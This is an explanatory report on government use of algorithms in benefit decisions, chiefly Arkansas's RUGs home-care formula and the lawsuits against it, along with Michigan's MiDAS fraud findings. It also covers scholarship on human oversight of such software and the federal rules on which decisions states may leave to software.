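Before 2013, a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and chose the number of hours, according to *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the nonprofit law office that fought the formula in court. In 2013 the department introduced ArPath, an electronic questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours. From 2016 nurses asked the same questions but no longer chose the hours. Software used the answers to put each person in one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), each with a fixed number of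 hours.

Soon after moving to Arkansas in 2008, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, began receiving 56 hours of home care a week. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how an aide came at 8 a.m. to get her out of bed and make breakfast, returned at lunch, and came back in the evening to put her to bed, where she stayed for the next 11 hours. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a computer and told her she would get 32 hours a week, although her condition had not improved.

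The best-documented cases are hers and those of two people who sued:

| Person | Condition | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours under RUGs | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tammy Dobbs | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Bradley Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Ethel Jacobs | Alzheimer's disease | 46 | 35 | 24% |

The figures for Ledgerwood and Jacobs come from Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, a 2017 newspaper report. Ledgerwood's mother had given up her job to look after him, and the program paid her for the hours it allowed, so cutting his hours also cut the family's income.

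### How the formula sorted people

InterRAI, an international nonprofit group of health researchers, designed the formula. Its president, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, began developing such tools for nursing homes in the 1980s. In Arkansas the process had four steps:

1. A nurse recorded the person's diagnoses, treatments and abilities. For activities such as eating, using the toilet and moving in bed, the scores ran from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent).
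2. The software picked out about 60 of the answers and ignored the rest.
3. It ran those answers through a kind of flowchart that ended in one of the 23 groups. Needing a breathing machine or intravenous feeding could lead to a group with more hours. For other people, the result depended on their diagnoses and scores.
4. The person received the hours that the department had attached to the group.

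Lecher reports that, for some people, a score of three instead of four on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. On ArPath's scale, that is the difference between "limited" and "extensive" assistance, and two careful nurses might well disagree about which applied.

InterRAI's formula supplied only the proportions between groups, such as one group needing twice as much care as another. The department decided how generous the program would be by choosing the actual hours. It could give those two groups 30 and 15 hours, for example, or 40 and 20. According to Legal Aid, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours.

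The hours it chose made large cuts unavoidable for many people. By November 2016, one person had qualified for the maximum of 81 hours and 158 people for 46, according to Legal Aid figures that Davis reported in *Judge*. Everyone else the department had assessed received 37 hours or fewer. Anyone who did not qualify for 46 or 81 hours therefore lost at least 19 hours (34 percent) if they had been getting 56, or at least 11 hours (23 percent) if they had been getting 48, no matter what the nurse saw in the home.

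### How many people lost hours

When the department reviewed the results in May 2016, it found that the formula had reduced hours for 47 percent of the people reassessed by then, raised them for 43 percent and left them unchanged for the other 10 percent.

Legal Aid put the 47 percent at about 4,000 people, roughly half the program. That number is a projection, because the formula had been in use for only about five months and many people had probably not yet had their annual reassessment. The department said it did not regularly keep such statistics. It never published the size of the cuts or the increases, so the average gain could have been smaller or larger than the average loss.

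About 100 people came to Legal Aid for help in the year before it published its guide. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours and had lost 20 to 60 percent of them. These clients don't represent everyone who lost hours, because people with small cuts had less reason to call a lawyer. But the low ceiling on hours supports Legal Aid's view that the people with the greatest needs fared worst.

Seven people who sued in state court alleged that their home-care hours were cut by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of a 2017 ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. They described going without food, staying in soiled clothing and not being turned regularly to prevent bedsores, according to the legal research site Midpage (2017).

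### The errors that came out in court

Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the cases, kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities." One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because they were an amputee. De Liban said that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours, because the new diagnosis moved them to a different branch of the flowchart. Fries denied this and said the formula accounted for it.

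During a federal trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Fries, who was testifying, to work out by hand which group Ethel Jacobs belonged in. Fries's answer did not match the department's. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted a mistake and said the department would restore her hours.

The software contractor, the Center for Information Management, had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes. Its president, Douglas Zimmer, told Lecher that the company had believed this was correct, and New York used the same version. In a report to the state, Fries found that the omission had hurt about 19 percent of beneficiaries, which would be roughly 1,500 people in a program of 8,000. He did not call it an error, but he judged the version with diabetes a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. More than a year after the trial, a state official said he believed the formula still did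 not count diabetes.

The company had also miscoded cerebral palsy, and Zimmer acknowledged that the error was the company's own. The mistake gave hundreds of people incorrect results, mostly by lowering their hours. In internal emails that Lecher saw, officials discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to a correction. One official eventually argued that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do."

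People who lost hours had almost no way to find such errors. According to Legal Aid, Craig Cloud, who ran the department's aging division, and members of his senior staff testified that they could not explain the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could. De Liban said nurses told clients, "It's not me; it's the computer." The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) notes that the failures came to light only because a lawsuit let lawyers examine the code and its documentation.

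At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed within the department and nine had won, according to De Liban. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. Michigan's judges, by contrast, rejected most of the fraud findings that reached them. An accusation of fraud fails if the agency has no evidence, but a hearing officer who cannot check a formula has little basis for overruling it, so the low success rate in Arkansas is poor evidence that the hours were right.

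People who appealed within 10 days could keep their old hours until the hearing, but they owed the department for the extra care if they lost.

### The state's case for a formula

The department argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favoritism and inconsistency, and that the new assessment was much more objective. It also pointed out that many people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence that nurses were biased. Inconsistency is plausible even without such evidence, because nurses had wide discretion, but a formula that depends on a nurse's scores can't remove all of it.

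Fries defended the formula as a way to divide limited resources according to research. He thought it did not matter that most people could not follow it, telling Lecher, "My washing machine isn't simple." But Jacobs's family had no way of knowing that the software had put her in the wrong group.

Fries nevertheless harshly criticized how Arkansas had introduced the formula. He said he always recommended preserving existing clients' hours or reducing them gradually, and giving staff some room to adjust the results, but that the state had ignored this advice.

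The strongest argument from the Arkansas Department of Human Services was federal approval. Medicaid pays for this kind of home care under a waiver, which lets a state depart from some of the usual federal rules. The department said federal officials approved the ARChoices waiver on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to set hours. The federal government paid about 70 percent of the program's cost, and the department said the federal government could withhold that money if Arkansas broke the waiver's terms.

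Legal Aid answered that federal regulations did not require a formula. Nurses had set the hours in the federally funded program until the end of 2015, and for three of those years they used ArPath.

In June 2018 the department asked the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services which side was right. George Failla, a deputy director of its long-term care division, replied that the agency had approved no other method for ARChoices and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion." Arkansas therefore could not let nurses set the hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. De Liban called the state's letter to Failla "very short and slanted" and said the answer contradicted the agency's own practice.

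Failla's email settled what Arkansas could do under the waiver it had. It cited no regulation requiring a formula, so it did not refute Legal Aid's narrower argument. The waiver could also have allowed a different formula or more hours for each group.

The department's own estimates suggest that cutting hours could cost more than it saves. The department put the average total cost of serving someone in ARChoices at $18,170 a year, compared with $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution, so each person who moved to a nursing home because of a cut would cost about $32,000 more a year.

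### The federal case

Legal Aid sued the department's director in federal court in May 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Jacobs. Both had also appealed within the department, and those appeals kept their hours in place. Ledgerwood won his appeal in June because the department had not adequately explained the cut, so he no longer had a dispute for the federal court to decide. Jacobs's son dropped her appeal so that her federal case could continue.

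In July, Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. ordered the department not to reduce Jacobs's hours before he made a final decision, but he refused to block the assessment tool for everyone else (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016)). After a three-day trial, he ruled partly for each side.

Jacobs won her claim about notice, so the department could not cut her hours until it had explained why in terms she could use. She lost her claim that the program had no "ascertainable standards," meaning rules that people could find out and that limited what officials could do. In a later order on legal fees, Marshall called this claim "the core of the case." Partly because she lost it, he awarded Legal Aid only half the fees it had requested, as part of a total award of $83,787.

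The department argued that Jacobs had gained little she could not have won in her own appeal. Marshall disagreed, because he had required a "substantial renovation and expansion" of the notice. The department began sending people lists of the assessment items that had changed since the previous year. Arkansas kept its system but gave people better explanations, as Indiana did after its highest court required denial letters to give individual facts.

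Jacobs died at 90, eleven days after Marshall announced his ruling. Dobbs's hours went back up after the ruling, then down again once the department changed its notices and resumed using the formula. She appealed, and the department restored her hours at about the time it discovered the cerebral palsy error.

### The state case

In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six other beneficiaries tried a different argument in Pulaski County Circuit Court in Little Rock. They said the department had never properly announced that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment. The Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give the public at least 30 days' notice and a chance to comment before making a new rule.

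On February 7 Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and reducing their hours under RUGs. The order did not protect anyone else. The department appealed, arguing that it had substantially complied with the law and that beneficiaries had known about the change.

The Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld the temporary order in November 2017. It found that the plaintiffs would probably win on the question of notice, that money could not make up for the harm they faced, and that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing. The court was deciding only whether to keep the order in place during the lawsuit.

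Griffen issued his final judgment on May 14, 2018. The department's public notice about ARChoices had not mentioned the new way of setting hours, and the department had told participants in a letter that they would keep receiving "the same services," according to Davis in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in the state "unless or until" it had properly adopted the rule.

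His objection would have applied equally to a rule that told nurses to cut everyone's hours by a third, because it did not depend on whether the formula was accurate, whether anyone understood it or whether a computer applied it. The plaintiffs had chosen a claim they could prove from the public notice alone, but winning it could only force the state to start again.

### The emergency rule

The department tried to get around the 30-day process. Arkansas law lets an agency adopt a rule without notice for up to 120 days if there is "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or if a federal requirement makes it necessary. On May 17, three days after the judgment, the department asked a legislative committee to approve an emergency rule containing the same formula, saying it could not assess anyone without the rule. The committee agreed, and the rule took effect the next day.

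Griffen suspended it on May 21 and found the department in contempt of court two days later. He called the emergency "manufactured." At the hearing, Rose Naff, the official who had signed the justification, testified that she knew of no facts showing imminent peril. She also said the state would not lose federal money for people already in the program. Griffen later ordered the department to publish monthly figures on its assessments and referred its lawyers to the committee that disciplines attorneys.

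The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* in April 2019. Justice Womack wrote for the majority that a party can be in contempt only for breaking an order's express terms. Griffen's order had required the department to adopt the rule properly, and the emergency procedure was a lawful way to do so.

Chief Justice Kemp wrote in dissent that the real question was whether there had been an emergency at all. He said the department had readopted the same method the judge had barred and had offered no evidence of imminent peril. The majority's reading fits the wording of Griffen's order, but Griffen issued it because the public had not had a chance to comment, and the emergency rule denied them that chance again.

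The dispute also affected people outside the lawsuit, because the department said it had no lawful way to assess anyone and stopped processing new applications. By mid-June 870 applications were waiting, and by October almost 2,400. More than 2,800 people already in the program were overdue for their annual assessment. Some of them may have welcomed the delay, since it kept their old hours in place, but new applicants had to wait for help.

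### Adopting the rule again

The department published notice of a permanent rule on July 6, according to the Arkansas Secretary of State's *Arkansas Administrative Rules*, then took public comments and held five hearings around the state. It filed the final rule on September 21. Griffen accepted that the department had now followed the law and lifted the ban on October 8. The Arkansas Supreme Court therefore dismissed the department's appeal against the May judgment as moot, because a decision would no longer have any practical effect.

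A court barred Arkansas from using the formula for nearly five months. The lawyers who fought it wrote in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that a court had thrown it out, but the state was free to use it again from October. The state stopped using it only because it had a replacement ready for January 2019. Lecher reported in March 2018, before Griffen's judgment, that officials were already planning the switch, so the judgment can't be the only reason for it. The lawyers also credit pressure from legislators and news coverage, which probably helped.

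### The replacement and the loss of eligibility

RUGs had changed how many hours people received, but the new assessment could remove them from the program altogether. De Liban, the lawyer challenging the cuts, said about 30 percent of people who had previously qualified were no longer eligible under it, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). It is not clear whether that figure covers everyone in the program or only those reassessed by then.

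ARChoices is for people who need an "intermediate" level of nursing-home care, so some people lost their place because the assessment found their needs either too small or too great. A person the state considers too disabled for the program may then have to enter a nursing home, which the program is meant to prevent.

Ginger Elder of Jonesboro sued in May 2019, and Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore joined the suit in 2020. The department had reduced or ended their care after the new assessments, even though all three immediately appealed and asked to keep their care in the meantime. They went several months without help bathing, using the toilet, getting out of bed and cooking, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*.

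The suit was about the timing of the cuts, not the assessment itself. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a state must offer a hearing before it stops benefits that someone depends on. Legal Aid says it told the department more than 20 times that it was breaking this rule. The lawyers sued individual officials for damages, and the officials claimed qualified immunity. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2022, and the federal appeals court that covers Arkansas agreed that December.

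Six months later another federal appeals court gave immunity to the two Michigan supervisors in the MiDAS case. That case concerned the collection of past payments, whereas Arkansas had cut off care that people were still using. The Arkansas facts are much closer to *Goldberg*, which probably explains the different result.

The department settled in July 2023 for $460,000. Each of the three plaintiffs received $120,000, and the other $100,000 went to Legal Aid for its fees and costs. The department also agreed to:

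- continue care automatically during a timely appeal unless the person opts out, where previously people had to ask;
- allow 35 days to appeal instead of 30;
- revise its notices and appeal procedures;
- meet Legal Aid at least every quarter and report how many timely appeals it had received.

The automatic continuation probably matters most. Someone who appeals on time no longer has to make a separate request to keep their aide, so a mistaken assessment should do less harm before anyone corrects it. The settlement did not require the state to change how it assessed people or to restore nurses' control over hours.

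### How the state sets hours now

ARChoices still uses a standardized assessment to place each person in a tier, which helps determine whether they qualify for the program. In a November 2025 memorandum, Hill's *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*, the department proposed adding the "tier logic" for ARChoices to its published manual from April 2026. It described the tier logic as current practice, which suggests that the manual had not previously explained it in full.

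For personal care, a separate Medicaid service for people outside ARChoices, the same proposal would instead drop the single assessment tool and the contractor that applied it. Registered nurses would assess people's needs with a form and a treatment plan. The department expected its rule changes to save about $6.2 million a year in total.

Arkansas calculates personal care hours with a written method called the Task and Hour Standards. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the method determines how many hours are reasonable and medically necessary for the daily tasks a person needs help with. ARChoices appears to set attendant-care hours in a similar way.

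This kind of calculation is much easier to follow than RUGs. If the state allows a person 30 minutes a day for bathing, 20 for dressing and 60 for meals, the total is 110 minutes a day, or just under 13 hours a week. If bathing takes an hour, the person can see the mistake and ask for another three and a half hours a week. Under RUGs, Ethel Jacobs's family needed a lawsuit and the designer of the formula to find out that her hours were wrong.

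## Does putting a person back in the process restore judgment?

Employees handled cases in all three states throughout the period of automation. Michigan examiners issued some fraud findings themselves, Arkansas nurses questioned patients at home, and Indiana state employees made the final eligibility decisions. But none had the freedom caseworkers once had to look at someone's situation and reach a different answer.

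### Discretion and where it went

The political scientist Michael Lipsky described that freedom in 1980. He used the term street-level bureaucrats for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over the benefits or penalties those citizens receive. No set of rules covers every situation, so these workers decide how the rules apply to each person. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out." In this sense, a caseworker makes policy when deciding whether to give a client another week to find a pay stub.

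Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how this discretion shrank as Dutch agencies computerized. Officials who awarded student grants used to know many of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store information and print letters. Automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, which gradually narrowed the officials' choices. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, employees typed in students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

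Bovens and Zouridis call an agency at this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the next stage, employees maintain the software, answer questions and handle objections, but nobody works on ordinary cases. Discretion belongs to the lawyers, managers and programmers who define vague terms and turn the law into decision trees. They can also misinterpret the law. A Dutch administrative court rejected the student-grant system designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses.

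Michigan's automatic fraud findings came close to the system-level model. The people who wrote the logic trees decided once, for every claimant, what an unanswered form proved, without seeing any of the files. Bovens and Zouridis observe that laws in if-then form are much easier to automate than laws that require an official to weigh competing considerations. Michigan's definition of fraud depended on the claimant's intent, which is hard to put in if-then form, so the agency treated a failure to respond as proof of intent.

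### Three jobs compared

A person can correct a wrong decision only if they can see the evidence, have the authority to override the result, and can take the time and trouble to do so. The jobs in the three states failed to meet these conditions in different ways.

| Job | Could they see the evidence? | Could they depart from the result? | Could they afford to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan examiner, 2013–2015 | Partly, since some records were missing or in another system | Not where the logic tree dictated the answer | Doubtful, after the agency had cut a third of its staff |
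| Arkansas nurse, from 2016 | Yes, in the patient's home | No, because the formula set the hours | It made no difference without the authority |
| Indiana task worker, 2007–2009 | Only what had reached the electronic file | Sometimes | Rarely, because of backlogs and performance targets |

Michelle Davison's case shows how little an examiner's involvement could change in Michigan. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, employees' names appeared beside every entry but one in the relevant part of her file. An examiner, Chris Corey, swore that he had decided the case on the information available at the time and that his manager had approved the decision. Nobody sent the questionnaire again to her new address, and the logic tree gave them no reason to.

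Hyon Pak's file is more puzzling. An employee had to type his handwritten answers from 2012 into MiDAS and open the fraud cases. About four hours later, the system moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed." One employee testified that she saw no evidence of automatic adjudication. Another, Pamela Sagady, swore that she had decided the cases herself, that she took an earlier fraud finding into account, and that she would have considered Pak's answers if he had responded. She may have meant the two later questionnaires he ignored, but the agency had his earlier answers in its system when it found him guilty.

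The Arkansas nurses had the best view of the evidence, and according to Midpage, they had set people's hours for about 17 years before the state switched to a formula. They kept some discretion afterward because they still decided whether a patient needed "limited" or "extensive" help. But they would have had trouble using it to correct an unfair result. The software ignored most of the answers, so a nurse would have had to know which ones counted and then record an answer she did not believe.

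Indiana had no software that dictated the result, and its problem was closer to that of the Dutch employees who typed in students' forms. Bovens and Zouridis report that Dutch managers came to think the focus on forms had harmed service, and that employees had something like a conveyor-belt job. Some Indiana operators still used their own judgment, but this did not help applicants when an early denial was the quickest way to clear the queue and a timeliness target rewarded operators for recommending one.

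### Why Michigan's figures don't measure the value of review

Michigan's reviewers reversed 85 percent of the computer-only findings and 44 percent of those that had involved an investigator. Charette called the lower rate an "improvement" (the quotation marks are Charette's) but still a very poor result. The difference does not by itself show that investigators prevented about half of the errors.

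But the two groups of cases differed from the start, and the gap could have appeared even if the investigators had improved nothing. Suppose that 80 percent of the computer-only cases rested on a claimant's silence, which the reviewers never accepted as proof, compared with 25 percent of the others, and that reviewers reversed a quarter of the remaining cases in both groups. The reversal rates would be:

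- computer only: 80% + (25% of the remaining 20%) = 85%
- with an investigator: 25% + (25% of the remaining 75%) = about 44%

These shares are invented because the agency did not publish the real ones. They show that the mix of cases alone could explain the entire difference.

Investigators also had to follow the logic trees, so they could not judge unresponsive claimants any more fairly than the software did. They may still have helped in other ways, such as by persuading a claimant to reply or an employer to send weekly wage records. To measure that, the agency would have had to assign similar cases at random to either an investigator or the software alone, which it did not do.

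### How people treat a computer's answer

Even a reviewer who has the authority to disagree with the computer may not do so. Danielle Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process* drew on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for information that might contradict it. The research found that people who operate automated systems tend to trust them, and sometimes rely on them even when they suspect a malfunction.

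Citron thought the same thing was happening in benefit offices. In Colorado, Texas and California, eligibility workers reviewed and finalized decisions that software had proposed, but many wrong decisions got through:

- In Colorado, state auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of a sample of food stamp applications and 41 percent of a sample of Medicaid cases.
- In Texas, a 2007 audit found that the software had reached the wrong result in four of six food stamp test cases.
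- In California, a 2007 class action alleged that the software had canceled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had not completed an annual review. The law did not require one.

Citron concluded that there was little meaningful difference between these systems and fully automated ones. The figures do not fully support this conclusion, because nobody counted the errors that workers caught before decisions became final. Some of the errors in Colorado may also have been the workers' own.

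Automation bias can't be the whole explanation either, because some Colorado workers knew that the software was wrong and entered false data to get around it. Officials even published 5,943 pages of workarounds. Like the nurses in Arkansas, these workers had no legitimate way to overrule the software, so training them to be more skeptical would not have addressed the problem.

The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs used human review on a much larger scale. Its raters could override software that rated veterans' disabilities, but according to Charette, who was relying on a paper by the California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, they did so in only 2 percent of 1.4 million ratings. Because the software awarded significantly more than human raters would have approved, the low override rate suggests that many raters let stand ratings they would not have given, rather than that the software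 was accurate. Some may have trusted the software, while others may have been reluctant to reduce a veteran's benefits.

People do better when they have something to check the computer's answer against. Between 2003 and January 2006, the federal Terrorist Screening Center received tens of thousands of possible matches between travelers and names on its watch list. In more than half, the traveler was not the person on the list. These matches are fairly easy to check, presumably by comparing details such as dates of birth. An examiner who sees only a flag and an empty questionnaire has no similar information to check the flag against.

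Citron also cites evidence that people are more likely to scrutinize a computer's suggestions after explicit training about automation bias, and that they show less bias when they must explain how much they relied on the computer. Some of this research came from aviation, where a pilot can often check a warning against another instrument, so the gains might be smaller in a benefit office.

### The case for fixed rules

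Restoring discretion also has drawbacks, which were common at the Dutch student-grant office before it computerized. Officials decided that a girl should receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Two students in the same situation could receive different amounts, and neither would necessarily learn why.

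A computer that applies a published rule does not notice the car. Citron, a critic of automation, accepts that rules make decisions more predictable, treat similar cases alike and cost less to apply. Bovens and Zouridis also cite Dutch research from 2000 that found a strong improvement in the legal quality of decisions when expert systems fully supported them. (Expert systems are programs that apply rules drawn from specialists or legislation.)

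Rules can also be easier to correct. If 50 caseworkers misunderstand a regulation in different ways, a supervisor has to find and retrain each of them. When Arkansas discovered that its contractor had miscoded cerebral palsy, it had one error to fix and could identify the hundreds of people affected. Michigan's reviewers were able to reverse thousands of income-spreading cases because the agency had made the same mistake in all of them.

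But someone has to find the error and want to fix it. Colorado's software wrongly applied income limits to women on Medicaid who had breast or cervical cancer. Newspapers reported the error, but the state still took about two years to correct it. In the meantime, the software applied the same wrong limit to every woman the rule covered, whereas a caseworker's mistake would have affected only that caseworker's clients.

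Fixed rules also discard information that people would want an official to consider. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, depending on the impression the driver made, and prosecutors could reduce a fine if a traffic sign had been missing. A new system then used cameras and a central collection agency to apply fixed fines. This removed the officer's bias, but a missing sign no longer affected the amount.

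### Citron's technological due process

Citron proposed that agencies use software for decisions where consistency matters more than attention to individual circumstances, but not for decisions that depend on extenuating circumstances or on vague terms that someone has to interpret. By this test, software should calculate a weekly benefit but should not decide whether a person meant to deceive. Home-care hours are harder to classify, because two people with the same needs should get the same help, but no questionnaire covers everything that affects what they need.

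She thought a person could be kept in charge without accepting prejudice or whim. Software can list the factors an official must consider and require the official to enter reasons and the weight given to each factor.

Her larger complaint was about procedure. The law traditionally gives people a hearing when an agency decides their case, and gives the public notice and a chance to comment when an agency makes a general rule. A program makes rules and decides cases at once. Programmers can change a rule's meaning when they turn it into code, and the software then applies the changed rule to people who never had a chance to comment on it. Arkansas followed this pattern when it adopted its formula without telling the public how it would set people's hours.

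Citron's remedies, which she called technological due process, include:

- an audit trail that records the facts and the rule behind every step of a decision;
- training for hearing officers in automation bias;
- a duty on hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's decision;
- publication of the source code, with exceptions for matters such as airline security.

The MiDAS log was a partial audit trail because it recorded who had moved a case forward but not why. A full trail for Khadija Cole's wage case would presumably have shown that her employer reported $9,534.85 for the quarter, the system divided that amount by 13, she did not reply, and a rule treated no reply as intent. An administrative law judge could have immediately spotted the two weak steps, dividing the wages by 13 and treating no reply as intent.

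She also wanted courts to adjust the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. An expert might charge $50,000 to find a fault in a program that has cost one child $5,000 in medical coverage. For that child's hearing alone, the expert is not worth the money, but if the same fault affects 1,000 children, correcting it is worth $5 million. Similarly, in Arkansas, the lawsuits that exposed one woman's wrong classification also revealed errors affecting many others.

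Most of these remedies would help only people who reach a hearing. In Michigan, only about 7 percent of the MiDAS fraud cases were resolved on appeal, so an audit trail would have done little in the rest if nobody requested it. Requiring examiners to read it before a finding went out might have helped more.

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) connected automation to the reason agencies have so much power, which is the belief that they bring expertise to complicated problems. That belief is hard to sustain when senior officials testify, as they did in Arkansas, that they know of no colleague who can explain the department's formula.

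### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan is more skeptical of human review than Citron is. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban decisions made solely by computer, some emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and some require a person's involvement to be meaningful.

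Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they usually cannot. The policies also give agencies a reason to adopt faulty systems, since a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that person.

The MiDAS litigation supports the second point. FAST and CSG used the examiners' involvement as a defense. If the examiners had only been following the logic trees, their involvement helped the contractors more than the claimants.

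Lack of time makes the problem worse. Green said human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). At five minutes per case, two employees could have signed off on all of the roughly 160 fraud determinations Michigan issued each working day, and the agency could truthfully have said that a person had reviewed every case.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. MiDAS would probably have failed at the first stage, because the agency had no good reason to think that an unanswered form proved intent.

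Public review makes an agency defend its choices, but it may not change them if the people affected have little political influence. Arkansas, for example, kept its formula after public comments and five hearings in 2018.

Reviewers can miss many errors and still catch some, so Green's evidence doesn't show that they are useless. They can also listen to a particular claimant explain that she had moved, which an institution approving a system in advance can't do. Green's demand for evidence is the more practical part of the proposal, because an agency could meet much of it with little effort. It could mix 100 files with known errors, such as wages averaged over a quarter, into its examiners' ordinary work and count how many they sent back. If they caught 90, the agency would have some grounds for relying on them, and if they caught only 10, it would know that before anyone lost a tax refund.

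## Which benefit decisions may US states leave to software today?

States may let software calculate benefits, pay unemployment claims and renew Medicaid coverage, but they may not let it decide that someone committed unemployment fraud. When a state ends or reduces benefits, federal rules mostly govern the notice and hearing the recipient gets, and leave the state a good deal of freedom to choose whether a person or software makes the decision.

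| Decision | May software make it alone? |
|---|---|
| Unemployment: ordinary overpayment | Only if the claimant had proper notice and did not reply, and other evidence proves the amount |
| Unemployment: fraud | No |
| Medicaid: renewing coverage | Yes, if reliable records show that the person qualifies |
| Medicaid: ending coverage | Federal rules do not clearly forbid it, but the person must get notice and a chance to appeal |
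| Food stamps: certifying a household | No, because merit-system employees must do it |

### Unemployment insurance

The rule against automatic fraud findings has not changed since October 2015. It appears in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16*, which the Department still lists as active, with no end date. The Department's ten newest letters to the states, up to *UIPL 01-27*, cover other subjects, such as disaster benefits and identity checks.

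In the 2015 letter, the U.S. Department of Labor also told states not to establish ordinary overpayments "without the input of agency staff." The Department later relaxed this in *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, a set of answers to states' questions. Software may now issue an overpayment determination by itself if the case doesn't involve fraud, the claimant has ignored a proper notice, and the employer or someone else has supplied enough information to prove the overpayment for a particular week.

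A quarterly wage total does not meet that standard, so a state can't rely on the averaging that MiDAS used. The Department lets a state divide a paycheck among the weeks it covers only if the pay period is a month or less, the state has first asked both the employer and the worker for weekly figures and received none, and the claimant gets a chance to correct the result. Theresa Martin split her two-week checks in half, and MiDAS recorded fraud.

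States also may not give an unanswered letter as much weight as Michigan did. After a warning, a state may stop someone's current payments until they reply, but it may not treat their silence as proof that it overpaid them in earlier weeks. The state must also confirm a computer match with the employer or the claimant. Checking a second database is not enough, which is sensible because both databases may contain the same mistake by the employer.

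The state has to do all this quickly. If a match turns up on a Tuesday, the agency has until Friday of the following week to find the claimant ineligible or make the payment. The deadline gives states a reason to automate, but it also protects claimants, because an agency that runs out of time has to pay.

The rules have gaps. They let states give claimants as few as seven days to respond, and they set no minimum for how much of a fraud investigation an examiner must do personally. The Department also does not approve vendors' products in advance, even when it pays for them, so federal officials might discover a faulty system only after it has harmed people.

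### Medicaid and food stamps

Medicaid allows much more automation. Under federal rules, states must try to renew a person's coverage from reliable information they already have, such as wage and Social Security records, before asking the person for anything. If the records show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage and no employee has to open the file. Otherwise, the state sends the person a form.

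Merit-staff rules do little to stop states from using software to decide eligibility. A state may give the power to decide Medicaid eligibility only to government agencies that hire on merit, but the rule concerns organizations and their employees, and a state can treat its software's decision as the agency's own. In Tennessee, for example, software built by one contractor decides Medicaid eligibility, while about 400 employees of another contractor answer calls about Medicaid but do not decide eligibility.

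States may leave fewer decisions to software in the food stamp program than in Medicaid. The Food and Nutrition Act requires merit-system employees to certify households, and federal rules generally require an interview when a household applies and at least once a year afterward. Software can check records and calculate the benefit. But while states can renew Medicaid coverage without contacting the household, they can't do this for most households on food stamps.

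### Why approving is different from denying

The Constitution protects people from losing property without due process, so someone whom a computer wrongly approves for benefits has no due process complaint about the approval. The U.S. Department of Labor's notice rules similarly require states to explain decisions that go against a claimant.

Approving and ending benefits also require different evidence. Software can approve someone for Medicaid by finding one eligibility category that fits, but to end coverage correctly it has to rule out dozens. A wage record showing a low income is good evidence that a person qualifies, but a missing record may only mean that the agency lost it. An accusation of fraud is harder still to support because records rarely show what a person intended.

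When a state wrongly approves benefits, taxpayers lose money and the recipient may have to repay the benefits. Michigan's agency mistakenly paid Gregory Saltzman for months and then accused him of fraud. Still, a state can usually correct a mistaken payment later, while someone who wrongly loses medical coverage may miss treatment before the state fixes the error.

A state could use this difference by letting software approve the easy cases so employees have more time for the rest. The state gains much less if the software also cuts off everyone who doesn't return a form.

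### Tennessee's Medicaid system

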